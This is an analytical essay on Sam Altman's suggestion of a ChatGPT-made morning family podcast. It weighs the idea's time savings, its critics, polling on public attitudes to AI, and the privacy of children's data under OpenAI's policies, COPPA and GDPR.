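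Katz also says she is tired of other people judging her. In the Lurie survey, a third of parents expected other parents to judge them for using AI, and 16 per cent felt guilty about it.

### The podcast as a family briefing

The parents named in news reports defend using AI to help with organisation, but none of them defends the podcast. The closest parallel to the podcast is a written briefing that Business Insider's *Ford Exec Uses AI to Build Family ‘Chief of Staff’* (2026) described about two months before Altman's post. By four each morning, an AI assistant has gone through the email and calendars of Whitney Stefko Dover and her husband and sent her the "Daily Dover". It covers their two young sons' school schedules, who is looking after them, camp drop-offs, family birthdays and when to put the recycling out. It ends with a draft reminder text for her husband and another for the au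 pair.

"It sounds so silly, but it has really improved my marriage," Stefko Dover said, explaining that she no longer feels resentful about how much she has to carry around. Most of the information in the briefing was already in the family's email and calendars, but now her husband and the au pair get it without her having to remember to tell them. The briefing closely resembles the podcast Altman suggested, except that it covers the recycling and has no news or voice.

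A recording can also include the children, unlike an email to their parents. Leo, who is six, won't check a shared calendar, and Ana can't read one while driving, but all three can listen to a recording in the car. When the programme mentions Maya's four o'clock match, Maya may say that her gloves are at her father's house. That wasn't in any calendar, and Ana now has nearly eight hours to deal with it. The podcast lets everyone in the car check the day's plan against what they know, and it gives them something to talk about. A parent can pause it and ask "Are you looking forward to it?", which is what Hirsch wanted parents to do.

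The podcast might also spare the family some nagging. If Johnson and her husband stopped arguing about dinner once the suggestion came from an app, a nine-year-old might take a reminder about gloves better from a recording than from her mother. This is a guess, and some children would find the recording much more annoying than a parent's reminder.

The car is a poor place for reminders, however. If the gloves are on Maya's bedroom floor, hearing about them at 8.12 is too late, whereas the same programme at breakfast would have been useful. Ana could easily play it then, but breakfast is noisy, people wander off, and she would lose the advantage of the car, the one place where the children have to sit still together. A family that wants reminders should therefore listen at breakfast, though the drive, as Altman suggested, may work better for one that wants something to talk about.

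### Whether the podcast saves any time

In Altman's wording, which Manual do Usuário reproduces, the parent connects the calendars and explains the children's interests once, and only the podcast is made "every morning". This partly answers the common-sense objection that a parent who can type in the children's interests and schedules has already done the work. Ana would also enter the match in her calendar whether or not anyone made a podcast, so entering it is no extra work.

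On Daminger's four-stage account, the objection applies much more strongly to a podcast made from a calendar than to Ollie or the Daily Dover. The match is in the calendar because Ana read the coach's message, saw that the match clashed with a dental appointment, decided which to move and wrote down the result. By the time the podcast can mention the match, she has already anticipated, identified and decided, and the software helps with one piece of the monitoring. An app that reads the family's email can do more, because it may find the fixture in the coach's message before Ana does.

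The set-up isn't quite a one-off either. Ohai's *ChatGPT co-parent vs AI household manager* says that parents who run a home with ChatGPT end up writing detailed prompts, copying information between tools and re-entering dates in calendars. Ohai sells a competing assistant, so it benefits if parents find ChatGPT laborious, but the list is plausible. Even Katz calls scheduling with AI "slightly complicated".

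The following example, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the school year has 36 weeks and Ana takes an hour to set up the podcast. She then spends two minutes each school day checking the script and five minutes a week correcting the instruction when Leo loses interest in trains or the jokes go stale, a total of 15 minutes a week. A plain written briefing, with no jokes or audio, takes 15 minutes to set up. Reading it takes one minute each school day and correcting it takes two minutes a week, a total of seven minutes a week.

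How much time Ana saves depends on how she manages now. She may spend five minutes every morning (25 minutes a week) piecing the day together from several calendars and messages. Or she may carry most of it in her head and need only a one-minute glance each morning (five minutes a week). The table assumes either briefing would replace all of that time.

| | Set-up | Weekly upkeep | Over the year, if Ana now spends 25 minutes a week | Over the year, if Ana now spends 5 minutes a week |
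|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | saves 5 hours | costs 7 hours |
| Written briefing | 15 minutes | 7 minutes | saves about 10½ hours | costs about 1½ hours |

In the better case, the podcast saves ten minutes a week, so it takes six weeks to recover the hour spent setting it up. An organised parent never recovers that hour. Different guesses would change the totals, but the written briefing should save more time than the podcast for almost any family, because the voice, the jokes and the octopuses take time to get right and don't help with the planning. If time is scarce, as Peck says, it makes more sense to ask ChatGPT for a list. The only reason to add the podcast would be that the family enjoys it or talks about it.

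Most of the upkeep in the example is checking. If Ana stopped reading the script, the podcast would, in the better case, save her 11 hours over the year instead of five. But on the morning of the waterlogged pitch, Maya would hear about a match that wasn't happening. To get the larger saving, Ana would have to trust the calendar and the software enough not to check.

The hour at the start also matters more than its length suggests, because it falls on people who are already short of time. The Persistent's writer felt overwhelmed by the choice of tools and unsure where to begin. Medill's *Research suggests less busy parents use AI more*, an interview with a researcher at Northwestern University, says that parents adopt new tools "because they have the time and trust to integrate them", and not because they need them most. If so, many parents in Peck's position never reach the point where the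 tools save them time.

### Where the saved time goes

Advocates usually say that the time saved goes back to the family. Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) argued that an AI assistant for carers would free "time and energy for empathy, creativity, and connection", and that learning which parts of care a machine can do would also teach people which parts should stay human. A founder of Ohai told Fast Company Middle East that worry about logistics affects couples and then their children. Both claims are reasonable, but both come from people with a commercial interest, since Patel Thompson founded Milo. Still, this is the most direct answer to Hirsch, because a mother who isn't mentally rearranging the afternoon's lifts is better company in the car.

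The consulting firm PwC has estimated that AI help with unpaid household work would be worth $330 billion if 40 per cent of people adopted it, counting lower stress as well as saved hours. Cooper, a sociologist at Stanford, doubts that the saved time will stay free. Cooper cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), which documented how washing machines and vacuum cleaners increased women's work, because standards of cleanliness rose and housewives took on more. Cooper expects AI to have a similar effect at a time when mothers already feel pressure to be perfect.

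The new tools may also leave the work with the same person. Cai, Dong and Xie (2025), in *The Digital Second Shift*, found that women make up nearly two-thirds of the users of parenting apps in China, compared with fewer than half for a typical non-parenting app. The share was highest in cities where women had higher incomes and more education, which suggests that prosperity alone doesn't even out the work. *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better ‘Coparent’ Than Men* describes a mother who promotes AI on social media while her partner hardly appears in her videos. An agent that reminds Ana of everything lightens her load but doesn't give any of it to the children's father. Stefko Dover's agent does shift a little to her husband, because it drafts the message to him.

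In *Why AI Agents Won't Fix Motherhood*, DeLoach Jones (2026) responded to a second uproar, in October, over how the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer uses AI as a parent, and said that Mayer had misidentified the problem. Critics in the New York Times report likewise said that families lack proper support and that better reminders won't supply it. They may well be right, but Peck can connect a calendar tonight, much sooner than she could arrange cheaper childcare.

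Cowan's history is a bigger problem for the podcast than for the calendar. A reminder about a library book helps a parent meet a standard the school has already set. Before July 2026, nobody expected parents to make a personalised radio programme for the school run, but if half of Maya's class had one, Ana might feel she ought to make one too.

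## The complaint that AI executives misjudge what people want

In the Ukrainian translation that InternetUA published, the comedian Gianmarco Soresi called Altman blind to the public's interests. This complaint about Altman's judgement would still apply even if every child who heard a family podcast loved it.

On 5 August, NextDraft broadened the complaint to "many AI executives", saying they are bad at marketing their own products and view the world very differently from "the rest of us". An executive can have either failing without the other. One with ordinary tastes, for instance, can still describe a sensible idea badly.

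Suppose Altman had written that ChatGPT could check the family calendar each morning and suggest three things to ask the children about in the car. Ana would connect the same calendar and type in the same facts about octopuses and trains, but she wouldn't need audio, the one part ChatGPT Work couldn't readily make. Hirsch could hardly have asked why she didn't just talk to her children, because Altman would have been suggesting that she do so. Even 量子位, which mocked Altman at length, thought it reasonable for AI to prepare a few conversation topics, as long as the parent asked the questions and listened to the answers.

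Much of the trouble came from having ChatGPT do the talking. The post doesn't show whether Altman noticed the difference this made. If he didn't, he marketed a decent idea badly, but if he did and still preferred the recording, NextDraft's second charge looks stronger.

Matthew Gasda argued in UnHerd that AI companies need very large numbers of customers to pay for their computing, and that use outside technical fields isn't growing fast enough to cover the cost. This gives them a reason, on his account, to push AI into parts of life that don't need it and to try out ideas in public to see which succeed. An executive can therefore make suggestions knowing that some will flop. Gasda thought Altman's post should worry OpenAI's investors more than the public.

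### What Altman had said before

Altman had talked about ChatGPT and parenthood in public at least three times before July 2026. OpenAI advertised a discussion of "AI-powered parenting" in *Episode 1*, its listing for the first OpenAI Podcast in June 2025. Parenthood was the episode's first topic after the introduction and took about three minutes.

Freedman (2025) reported Altman's remarks in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*. Altman's "constantly", which later coverage often repeated, referred to the first few weeks after his son's birth that February. By June he was mostly asking about stages of development, because he could "do the basics". He also predicted that his children would never be smarter than AI but would grow up "vastly more capable" than his own generation. He expected some people to form "problematic" parasocial relationships with AI, meaning one-sided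 attachments like those fans have to celebrities, and said society would have to work out new guardrails.

The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, told a story about a parent who was bored of discussing Thomas the Tank Engine with their child and let the child talk to ChatGPT's voice mode instead. According to TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’*, Altman nodded and said, "Kids love Voice Mode in ChatGPT." The story fits the critics' case much better than the family podcast does, because a machine that can answer takes over a conversation the parent found dull. TechRadar's writer wondered whether Altman's public relations advisers had taken the day off, and pointed out that ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13 under OpenAI's own guidelines.

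In December 2025, Jimmy Fallon asked Altman on *The Tonight Show*, an American late-night talk show, whether he used ChatGPT in raising his son. Altman said he did and felt "kind of bad about it", because he was asking a genius-level intelligence why his child kept dropping pizza on the floor and laughing. He said he couldn't imagine working out how to raise a newborn without it, although people clearly "did it for a long time, no problem". Kral (2026) writes in *DaddyGPT?*, an opinion piece on the left-wing site Truthout, that the studio audience roared with laughter at that. In a more serious example, Altman said ChatGPT had reassured him that it was normal for his son not to be crawling at six months.

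The reaction online was much less friendly. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman talks parenthood on Fallon* described a popular Reddit post titled "We’re cooked as a society", where one commenter told Altman to read a book and another wrote, "We need human connection more than ever". Someone quoted in Futurism's *Is It OK That My Baby Isn't Invested in AI Yet?* guessed that Altman had a full-time nanny who didn't consult ChatGPT. The conservative Daily Wire's *Tech CEO Dragged For Saying He Can’t Imagine Raising A Child Without* also reported the mockery, so the subject appealed to both ends of American politics.

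Altman had a better defence in December, over his question to ChatGPT about crawling, than in July, over the family podcast. In asking about crawling he was doing what many other parents do, while the podcast had no comparable group of existing users. Amanda Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article and has three children, would have asked a paediatrician about the crawling, but she conceded that new parents already search the web for symptoms in the middle of the night. Front Porch Republic's *The Age of AI Parenting* (2026), which is critical of the habit, lists fevers, tantrums and developmental milestones among the common questions.

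The December episode makes it harder to excuse the July post by saying that Altman didn't expect the criticism. Strangers had told him seven months earlier that he was replacing human contact with a machine. He had since seen far more serious evidence of hostility to AI. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of his house. Altman wrote afterwards that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts. Fortune (2026) reported that month that a growing number of Americans were rejecting AI, partly because of its danger to children.

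Altman evidently knew that many people were uneasy about AI, but he seems to have missed that a cheerful programme about a soccer game would provoke the same unease. He may instead have expected some mockery and posted anyway because it did not concern him.

### "Not for a while"

Altman discussed parenthood at more length with the journalist Laurie Segall in *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, a podcast interview released on 2 April 2026. He told her he hoped she didn't let her young son use AI yet. When she asked when his own son would be allowed to, he answered "Not for a while", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*. For now, he wanted the boy to "play in the dirt".

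Four months later, Altman suggested that other people's children listen every morning to podcasts made with ChatGPT. In the fuller wording that iHeartMedia (2026) released, his earlier remark is easier to reconcile with this. He said he didn't know when he would let his son "talk to AI", but would "rather be on the late end of what's reasonable". Maya and Leo would not be talking to AI, only listening to something Ana had made with it. They are also six and nine, whereas Altman's son was one, and "a while" could easily be over by the time he starts school.

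Altman's reasons for caution are less consistent with the podcast. He told Segall that his feelings had "changed hugely" about small children with iPads and algorithmic feeds, the endless streams of videos or posts that software picks for each user. He had seen that nobody could take the iPad away from some children a little older than his son. Software also tailors a family podcast to a particular child, but the podcast ends after three minutes and the parent holds the phone, so it lacks the feature that worried him most.

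The remark to Segall is harder to reconcile with the Thomas the Tank Engine story, in which a small child really was talking to AI and Altman's only comment was that children love it. His son was only four months old then, and Altman may have changed his mind since.

Altman also told Segall that he used to write letters every night for his children to read when they were older, until his lawyers made him stop. This suggests he does understand why a child would want to hear from a parent. 量子位 recalled another interview, in which he said that having no time to be with his child was the most painful thing in his life, and found it absurd that he would now hand a conversation to AI. A father that short of time could clearly use an agent that sorts out his calendar, but he would already be with his child on the drive to school.

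### Google's fan letter and Nadella's podcasts

Google had made a similar mistake two years earlier. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, it ran a television advertisement called "Dear Sydney" for its chatbot, Gemini. In it, a father explains that his daughter loves running and idolises the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. The girl wants to write to her, and the father says he is pretty good with words but this letter has to be just right. He asks Gemini to help, and to mention that his daughter plans to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record one day.

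Critics objected that a child's fan letter is charming because the child wrote it, spelling mistakes included. Some added that the father was teaching her that her own words weren't good enough. Alexandra Petri, then a humour columnist at The Washington Post, wrote that the advertisement made her want to take a sledgehammer to the television. Google at first defended it, then dropped it from its Olympic schedule in early August, saying it had "tested well" before airing.

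If the test was sound, ordinary viewers liked "Dear Sydney" and Google withdrew it to satisfy a vocal minority. But the test viewers may have been judging a warm film about a girl who runs, and may not have thought about who writes the letter until a columnist pointed it out. In that case, the executives did check what people wanted, but their test missed the problem. As far as anyone knows, Altman didn't test his idea on anyone before posting it.

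Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, drew milder criticism in May 2025 after telling Bloomberg Businessweek that he likes podcasts but doesn't exactly listen to them. He puts the transcripts into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and discusses them with it by voice on his drive to work. People online thought this missed the point of podcasts, which is largely the pleasure of hearing particular people talk.

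Nadella turned a podcast into a conversation, the reverse of what Altman proposed for families. People laughed at Nadella even though his case involved no child and deprived nobody of company. This supports Soresi's point that people can dislike such an idea without believing that it harms anyone. In both cases, and in Google's, the company's software shortened or took over something that many people do for its own sake. Meta has since tested StoryKit, an app that makes up children's stories, and Kral quotes its promise that users "don’t need to write a single word". Plenty of tired parents will welcome that at bedtime, but for anyone who likes inventing stories, the app offers to take over the enjoyable part.

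However, three embarrassments in two years are weak evidence about AI executives as a group. Their companies put out many advertisements, posts and interviews, and people remember the spectacular failures. To support a claim about "many" executives, NextDraft would need to show that they misjudge the public more often than people who sell cars or soft drinks, who have also made serious mistakes.

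### What the polls show

Polls are a better guide to how ordinary people feel about AI and human relationships. The figures here come from surveys of American adults carried out in mid-2025 by the Pew Research Center, Gallup (with Bentley University) and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. That was about a year before Altman's post, and opinion may have changed since.

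| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Will more use of AI make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships? | Worse 50%, better 5% |
| Pew, June 2025 | The same adults | How willing would you be to let AI assist with day-to-day activities? | At least a little, 73% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | 1,437 adults | Do you use AI for each of these purposes? | Finding information 60%, companionship 16% |
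| Gallup and Bentley, May 2025 | About 3,000 adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | More harm 31%, equal amounts 57% |

Pew's first result supports Soresi the most. Ten times as many people expected AI to damage relationships as to improve them, and anyone selling AI to families ought to know that. But the same people were mostly willing to let it help with their daily activities. They apparently distinguish between the two, and a podcast about a child's soccer game could fit either category. People will see it as a daily activity if they picture a calendar reminder with jokes, but as a matter of relationships if they picture a parent sitting silently while the podcast plays.

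The relationship question is also about people in general. A mother can believe AI is making other families stop talking and still think her own use is harmless. Her answer to Pew would then not reliably predict what she would buy.

AP-NORC asked about behaviour and found that few adults used AI for company. The share rose to a quarter among those under 30, which suggests that resistance to this use may weaken. Gallup asked about AI as a whole and didn't mention relationships. Most people gave the middle answer, and the proportion who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen from 40 per cent in 2023. In that survey at least, the typical American was ambivalent about AI and didn't share the contempt in the replies to Altman.

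Unlike these polls, Pew's 2024 research compared the public with people who build AI. It put the same questions to 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly among speakers at AI conferences. Forty-seven per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Fifty-one per cent of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. This gap is the best evidence for NextDraft's remark about seeing the world differently. The experts weren't chief executives, but people who run AI companies are probably at least as optimistic as people who speak at AI conferences.

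The polls support a narrower claim than Soresi's. People who work in AI are much more enthusiastic about it than the public, and the public is especially doubtful about AI and relationships. No pollster had asked parents whether they would dislike a family podcast.

Parents were meanwhile using ChatGPT more. According to estimates that the research firm Sensor Tower gave to TechCrunch, cited by 量子位, ChatGPT reached about 24 per cent of American parents with smartphones in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 per cent a year before. People can use a product every week and still resent being told to use it on the school run, so these figures don't show that parents were coming round, though an executive who looked only at them could reasonably think so.

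### Whether the mockery on X matters

Altman's defenders can rightly reply that jokes on X are a poor sample of the public, both for the reasons that apply to the like counts and because only about a fifth of American adults use X. Hirsch's reply could be very popular there even if most parents had never heard of the podcast. Van Leuven, who called Altman's suggestion "arguably unshare-ready", pointed out in the same report that some uses of AI for managing a family were becoming more popular than others, and cited a forecast that AI for childcare and parenting would be worth almost $42 billion by 2035. Such forecasts are often very inaccurate, but a comedian's post is not a reason to expect the market to collapse.

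This reply answers the claim that parents don't want the podcast, but it is a much weaker defense of Altman's salesmanship. He chose to publish on X, to an audience he has written for over many years, so he needed to predict how people there would react. If he wanted to reach stressed parents who don't enjoy mocking technology executives, he could have asked OpenAI's marketing staff to find them.

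Altman came close to accepting the general point three weeks later. On a podcast with David Senra, released on 23 August, he said the industry had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). He added that some public scepticism about rapid change was probably healthy.

Better explanation would help with some of the public's doubts, such as whether an agent can be trusted with a calendar. It would have done little for the family podcast, because Altman had already explained the idea in a few plain lines and most people who laughed at it seem to have understood it.

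## Objections about children's information and OpenAI's plans for families

Most of the jokes about Altman's post were about the car ride itself. 量子位 also raised questions about what a parent gives an AI company beforehand, namely the family's timetable and a description of the children. It asked how long the company keeps this information, whether everyone in the family agreed to share it, and whether the children can delete it when they grow up. OpenAI's policies address some of these questions, but American law covers less than a parent might expect.

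### What the programme discloses

In the invented example, Ana makes the podcast by giving OpenAI her children's first names, ages and interests, and Leo's birthday. OpenAI also learns from the calendar that Maya has a match at four on Thursday. Calendar entries often include a place, and this one might name the school. OpenAI would then have a record of where a nine-year-old will be at a particular time.

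Little of this information is secret. Every parent on the team knows when the match is, and Google already has the calendar. But now a second company has it too, along with a description of each child, and ChatGPT turns it all into readable prose every school morning. At 450 words a day over 180 school days, Ana's account would contain about 81,000 words about her children by the summer, roughly the length of a novel, and anyone who picked up her unlocked phone could read them.

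The calendar connection also gives ChatGPT access to more than the podcast needs. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT can access anything available to the connected Google account. On Ana's account, that may include dental appointments, the days the children spend with their father, and the names of Leo's party guests, whose parents have not agreed to this. ChatGPT is supposed to retrieve only what a request needs, but Ana asks for "today's events", which includes the dentist as well as the match.

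A careful parent could open a second Google account, share one calendar of matches and birthdays with it, and connect only that account to ChatGPT. The parent could also leave out the school's name, since Maya already knows it.

### Training, advertising and deletion

How OpenAI may use a calendar entry depends partly on whether ChatGPT repeats it. The company promises not to use data taken directly from a connected Google app to train its general models or choose advertisements. One exception is data "included in ChatGPT's response". A podcast script is a response, so if it mentions a sports match from the calendar, the promise apparently no longer covers that entry.

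| What Ana supplies | Could OpenAI train on it? | Could it affect the ads she sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries that ChatGPT reads but leaves out of the script | No, unless she sends the chat as feedback | No, with the same exception |
| Calendar entries that appear in the script | Yes, unless she has turned training off | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| The ages and interests that she types in | Yes, unless she has turned training off | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |

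Ana could easily trigger the feedback exception by accident, because pressing the thumbs-up button under a script she likes counts as sending feedback. If she turns off the training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI says it won't use her calendar data to improve its models, even where the data appears in a conversation. A parent who changes only one setting should probably change this one. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans are exempt from training by default.

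OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses advertisements based partly on the current chat. If the user leaves personalisation on, OpenAI can also use ChatGPT's personalised replies, past chats and memory. When the script counts down to Leo's seventh birthday, Ana might therefore see an advertisement for party bags underneath it. The children wouldn't hear the advertisement, because OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from the reply.

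OpenAI says advertisers don't see the chat and receive only totals such as views and clicks. It also shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. But this is Ana's account, so Leo's birthday could still influence which advertisements his mother sees. She can avoid them by paying for Plus or by accepting fewer messages on the free plan.

A parent who gives up on the podcast may not realise that deleting everything takes four separate steps: cancelling the task, disconnecting the calendar, deleting the chat and deleting any "memories", which are details that ChatGPT stores to personalise later conversations. Disconnecting the calendar stops ChatGPT from reading new entries but leaves the old scripts and memories in place. Deleting the chat removes the scripts but leaves the calendar connected and the memories intact.

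OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) sets a 30-day limit for removing what a user deletes. The company may keep some material longer for legal or security reasons. It also keeps material that it has already separated from the user's identity for training, so turning off the training setting later can't undo that earlier use.

The policy doesn't apply to content that OpenAI handles for customers of its API, the developer service that Ana would need for the Speech Generation Skill. If she made the audio that way, she would send OpenAI the same script a second time, under a different agreement.

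OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, and those under 18 also need a parent's permission. Ana is the user and her children only listen, so a recording seems to comply with the rule. If Leo, who is six, asked ChatGPT questions by voice, he would be using a service that isn't meant for children his age.

All these terms can change. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page on a site that tracks company policies, lists 20 versions and dates the latest change to September 2026. In that revision OpenAI added wording about collecting Free and Go users' advertising history and interests, so a parent who read the policy when Altman posted would need to read it again.

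### Why COPPA doesn't cover what a parent types

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998 to give parents control over what online services collect from young children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, writes and enforces the rule that implements the law. A court can impose penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation.

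COPPA applies to commercial services aimed at children under 13, and to general services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Both must tell parents what they collect and get their consent by a method that checks it comes from a parent. They must also keep the information secure, hold it no longer than they need to, and let parents see and delete it.

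The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amends the rule for the first time since 2013. It extends the definition of personal information to government identity numbers and biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, and tightens the requirements on security and retention. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, about three months before Altman's post. According to *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, companies may not keep children's data indefinitely and must get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information for training AI.

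Those protections would be useful to Maya and Leo, but they cover only information that a company collects *from* a child. In guidance for businesses and parents, the FTC's staff say that COPPA does not apply to information about children that a service collects from parents or other adults.

If Maya typed her full name and "I'm nine and I play in goal" into a children's game, COPPA would require the game's maker to get a parent's consent before collecting this information, and further consent before passing it to an AI company for training. COPPA doesn't require either consent if Ana types the same words into ChatGPT.

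The guidance gives the staff's view, which doesn't bind the FTC, and its text predates the 2025 amendments. But the FTC didn't change this point when it amended the rule. The agency repeated that the rule applies to information that services collect online from children. It added that a company that learns a visitor's age from another source, such as a reliable outside platform, hasn't collected personal information under the rule. In August 2026 the FTC was still referring companies to the staff guidance. Inside Privacy's *Federal Trade Commission Updates, Streamlines COPPA FAQs*, a note for lawyers, likewise explains that some photographs uploaded by adults fall outside COPPA. So the answer for what Ana types is fairly clear.

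Parents give their children's names and birthdays to airlines, dentists and summer camps. The limit makes sense because requiring these organizations to ask a parent's permission to record what the parent had just written down would achieve little. Even if COPPA applied to the podcast, Ana would be the one to consent on her children's behalf.

The children miss all the protections that follow consent, such as the legal limit on how long a company may keep their details. Some states' laws give users privacy rights. Elsewhere, whether Ana can delete the scripts or keep them out of training depends largely on OpenAI's policy.

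The position might change if Leo talked to ChatGPT in the car, because he would then be supplying information himself, and the FTC counts an audio file containing a child's voice as personal information. As ChatGPT is a general service, COPPA would apply only if OpenAI actually knew that a child under 13 was speaking. Ana has told ChatGPT that Leo is six, but it is much less clear that OpenAI therefore knows he is the one speaking. If OpenAI built a talking programme for six-year-olds, COPPA would apply whether or not the company knew who was using it, because the law covers services aimed at children.

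The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, protects information about a person whoever supplied it. Information about Maya's match is her personal data even if her mother typed it in. The regulation exempts Ana, as a private individual organising her household, but not the company that processes the information for her. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the United Kingdom and Switzerland, lists rights to see, correct and delete personal data and to object to some uses of it. OpenAI also asks users there for consent before it personalises advertisements.

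If Maya lived in Dublin as an adult, she could therefore ask OpenAI to erase what her mother had entered years earlier. This partly answers 量子位's question about children who grow up. But she would have to know that the scripts existed, and OpenAI would have to find the information about her in an account under her mother's name.

### Whether to ask the children

Neither COPPA nor OpenAI's settings require Ana to ask Maya. In the newsletter privacyux, a writer who advises companies on privacy and declares an interest in consent technology wants parents to consider whether a child knows that her schedule is going into the model. The newsletter relies on a 2017 survey of a related habit, parents posting about their children on social media.

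Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck, in *Parents’ and Children’s Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media*, surveyed 331 pairs of American parents and children, with the children aged 10 to 17. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all of the time), the children thought on average that parents should ask permission at a rate of 2.80. The parents put it at 2.57, and reported actually asking at 2.13. (One of the paper's tables seems to print the first two averages under the wrong headings, but the text and another table agree on this order.)

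The children and parents therefore gave fairly similar answers about how often parents should ask, with a gap of 0.23 that Moser and colleagues describe as small. The gap between how often parents thought they should ask and how often they did was nearly twice as large, at 0.44. Both groups also thought parents shared about the right amount. These children wanted parents to ask more often, but didn't want a veto over everything.

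They were content with posts about sport, school and hobbies, but objected to embarrassing photographs, accounts of their getting into trouble and anything about their boyfriends or girlfriends. The University of Michigan School of Information's summary, *Kids to Parents* (2017), lists soccer games first among the acceptable subjects, which suggests that Altman's example was among the least objectionable.

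The comparison has limits, because teenagers worry about posts largely because their friends will see them, while only the people in the car and a company would have access to the podcast. The survey didn't cover whether children mind a company holding their timetable, and Maya and Leo are younger than anyone in the sample.

But sometimes the car also carries someone whose opinion matters to the child. Suppose Maya's teammate shares the lift on Thursdays, and the calendar has "Maya speech therapy, 5.30" under the match. A podcast that lists the day's events could reveal the appointment to her friend. The children in the survey disliked having private matters shared online, and Maya might well feel the same about having hers shared in the car.

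Ana could play Maya the first episode at home and ask what she would rather leave out, which would take less time than connecting the calendar. Leo can say whether he wants his birthday mentioned, but a six-year-old can't really judge what it means for a company to keep a record of it, so Ana has to decide that for him.

### OpenAI's interest in families

OpenAI was recruiting for family products well before Altman's post. 量子位 dates the advertisement to July 2026, when TechCrunch reported it, but a copy of OpenAI's *Product Manager, Families* (2026) on an investment firm's jobs board is dated 5 May. The company offered $293,000 to $325,000 a year, plus equity, for a manager to decide its product strategy for families, caregivers and older adults. It wanted at least seven years' experience and suggested that a background in "trust-sensitive products" would help. The advertisement was gone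 by August, and 量子位 guessed that OpenAI had filled the job.

The advertisement introduces OpenAI's Youth Well-Being team, which builds age prediction, parental controls and access to crisis support. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Youth*, an advertisement for a similar job concerned with teenagers, uses the same description. The duties in the families role are more commercial. The manager would find out what users need, turn those needs into "high-impact product opportunities" and decide how to measure success. A manager could do both the safety work and the commercial work well, but the two will sometimes conflict. For example, a family assistant gets more useful as it learns more about the children, but a cautious safety team would want it to learn less.

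ChatGPT's growth among parents explains OpenAI's interest in families. Sensor Tower estimates that the app's reach among American parents with smartphones had grown by half in a year. 量子位 also cites Sensor Tower figures showing that people aged 35 and over rose from 26 to 31 per cent of ChatGPT's users worldwide over the same year, while those aged 18 to 24 fell from 34 to 29 per cent. eWeek's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Become Your Family's AI Assistant* says that OpenAI seems to be building on existing habits, because families already use AI for tax preparation, household planning and shopping.

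The advertisement named no product. OpenAI's European policy of 24 August allows parents to link their accounts with a teenager's but doesn't mention a shared account for families with younger children. The most concrete plan to become public was for a device. Axios cited a July Bloomberg report that OpenAI's first hardware would be a portable, screenless smart speaker designed as a "humanlike AI companion that lives in the home".

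That speaker would raise harder questions about children's information than the podcast. Children could talk to it, perhaps with no adult in the room, and the FTC lists smart speakers among the services that COPPA can cover. StoryKit, a children's story app that Meta has tested, raises easier questions because a bedtime story doesn't need a child's schedule or real name.

量子位 thought Altman's post revealed OpenAI's ambition to get to know whole families instead of individuals. The recruitment is better evidence of that ambition than the post. The post doesn't look much like part of a planned campaign, because Altman said he had heard the idea the night before, and the product he was promoting couldn't readily make the audio.

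A commercial motive is a reason to give Altman's enthusiasm less weight than that of a parent who had used the podcast for a school term, but it doesn't make the idea bad for families.

### The lawsuits and the parental controls

Critics of AI in the home also point to alleged harm to ChatGPT users. 量子位, citing the Associated Press, reported that seven families sued OpenAI in November 2025. Four alleged that ChatGPT had played a part in a relative's suicide, and three that it had reinforced harmful delusions. In August 2026 the outlet said OpenAI still faced the lawsuits.

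OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, adjust settings, restrict features and be notified if concerns arise about the teenager's well-being, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI consulted outside experts and groups including Common Sense Media on the design. Linking is voluntary and reversible, so the controls work best in families where the teenager has already agreed to them. 量子位 noted that OpenAI has admitted people can deliberately get round its safeguards.

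The controls don't protect Maya and Leo, who are too young to have accounts. They depend instead on Ana, who chooses what to type, reads the script if she has time and holds the phone.

The suicides and delusions in the lawsuits are risks of long private chats, which can go on for hours or weeks without anyone else seeing them. Those risks, like the risks of AI companions, don't apply to a three-minute recording that can't reply and that Ana hears in full.

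A short recording can still upset or embarrass a child if it includes a frightening news story or mentions speech therapy in front of a friend. Ana can stop it and talk with the children about what they heard, but she can't make the friend forget. The risks to the family's information come from what Ana types into ChatGPT and connects to it, so they exist even if the children listen only briefly or not at all.

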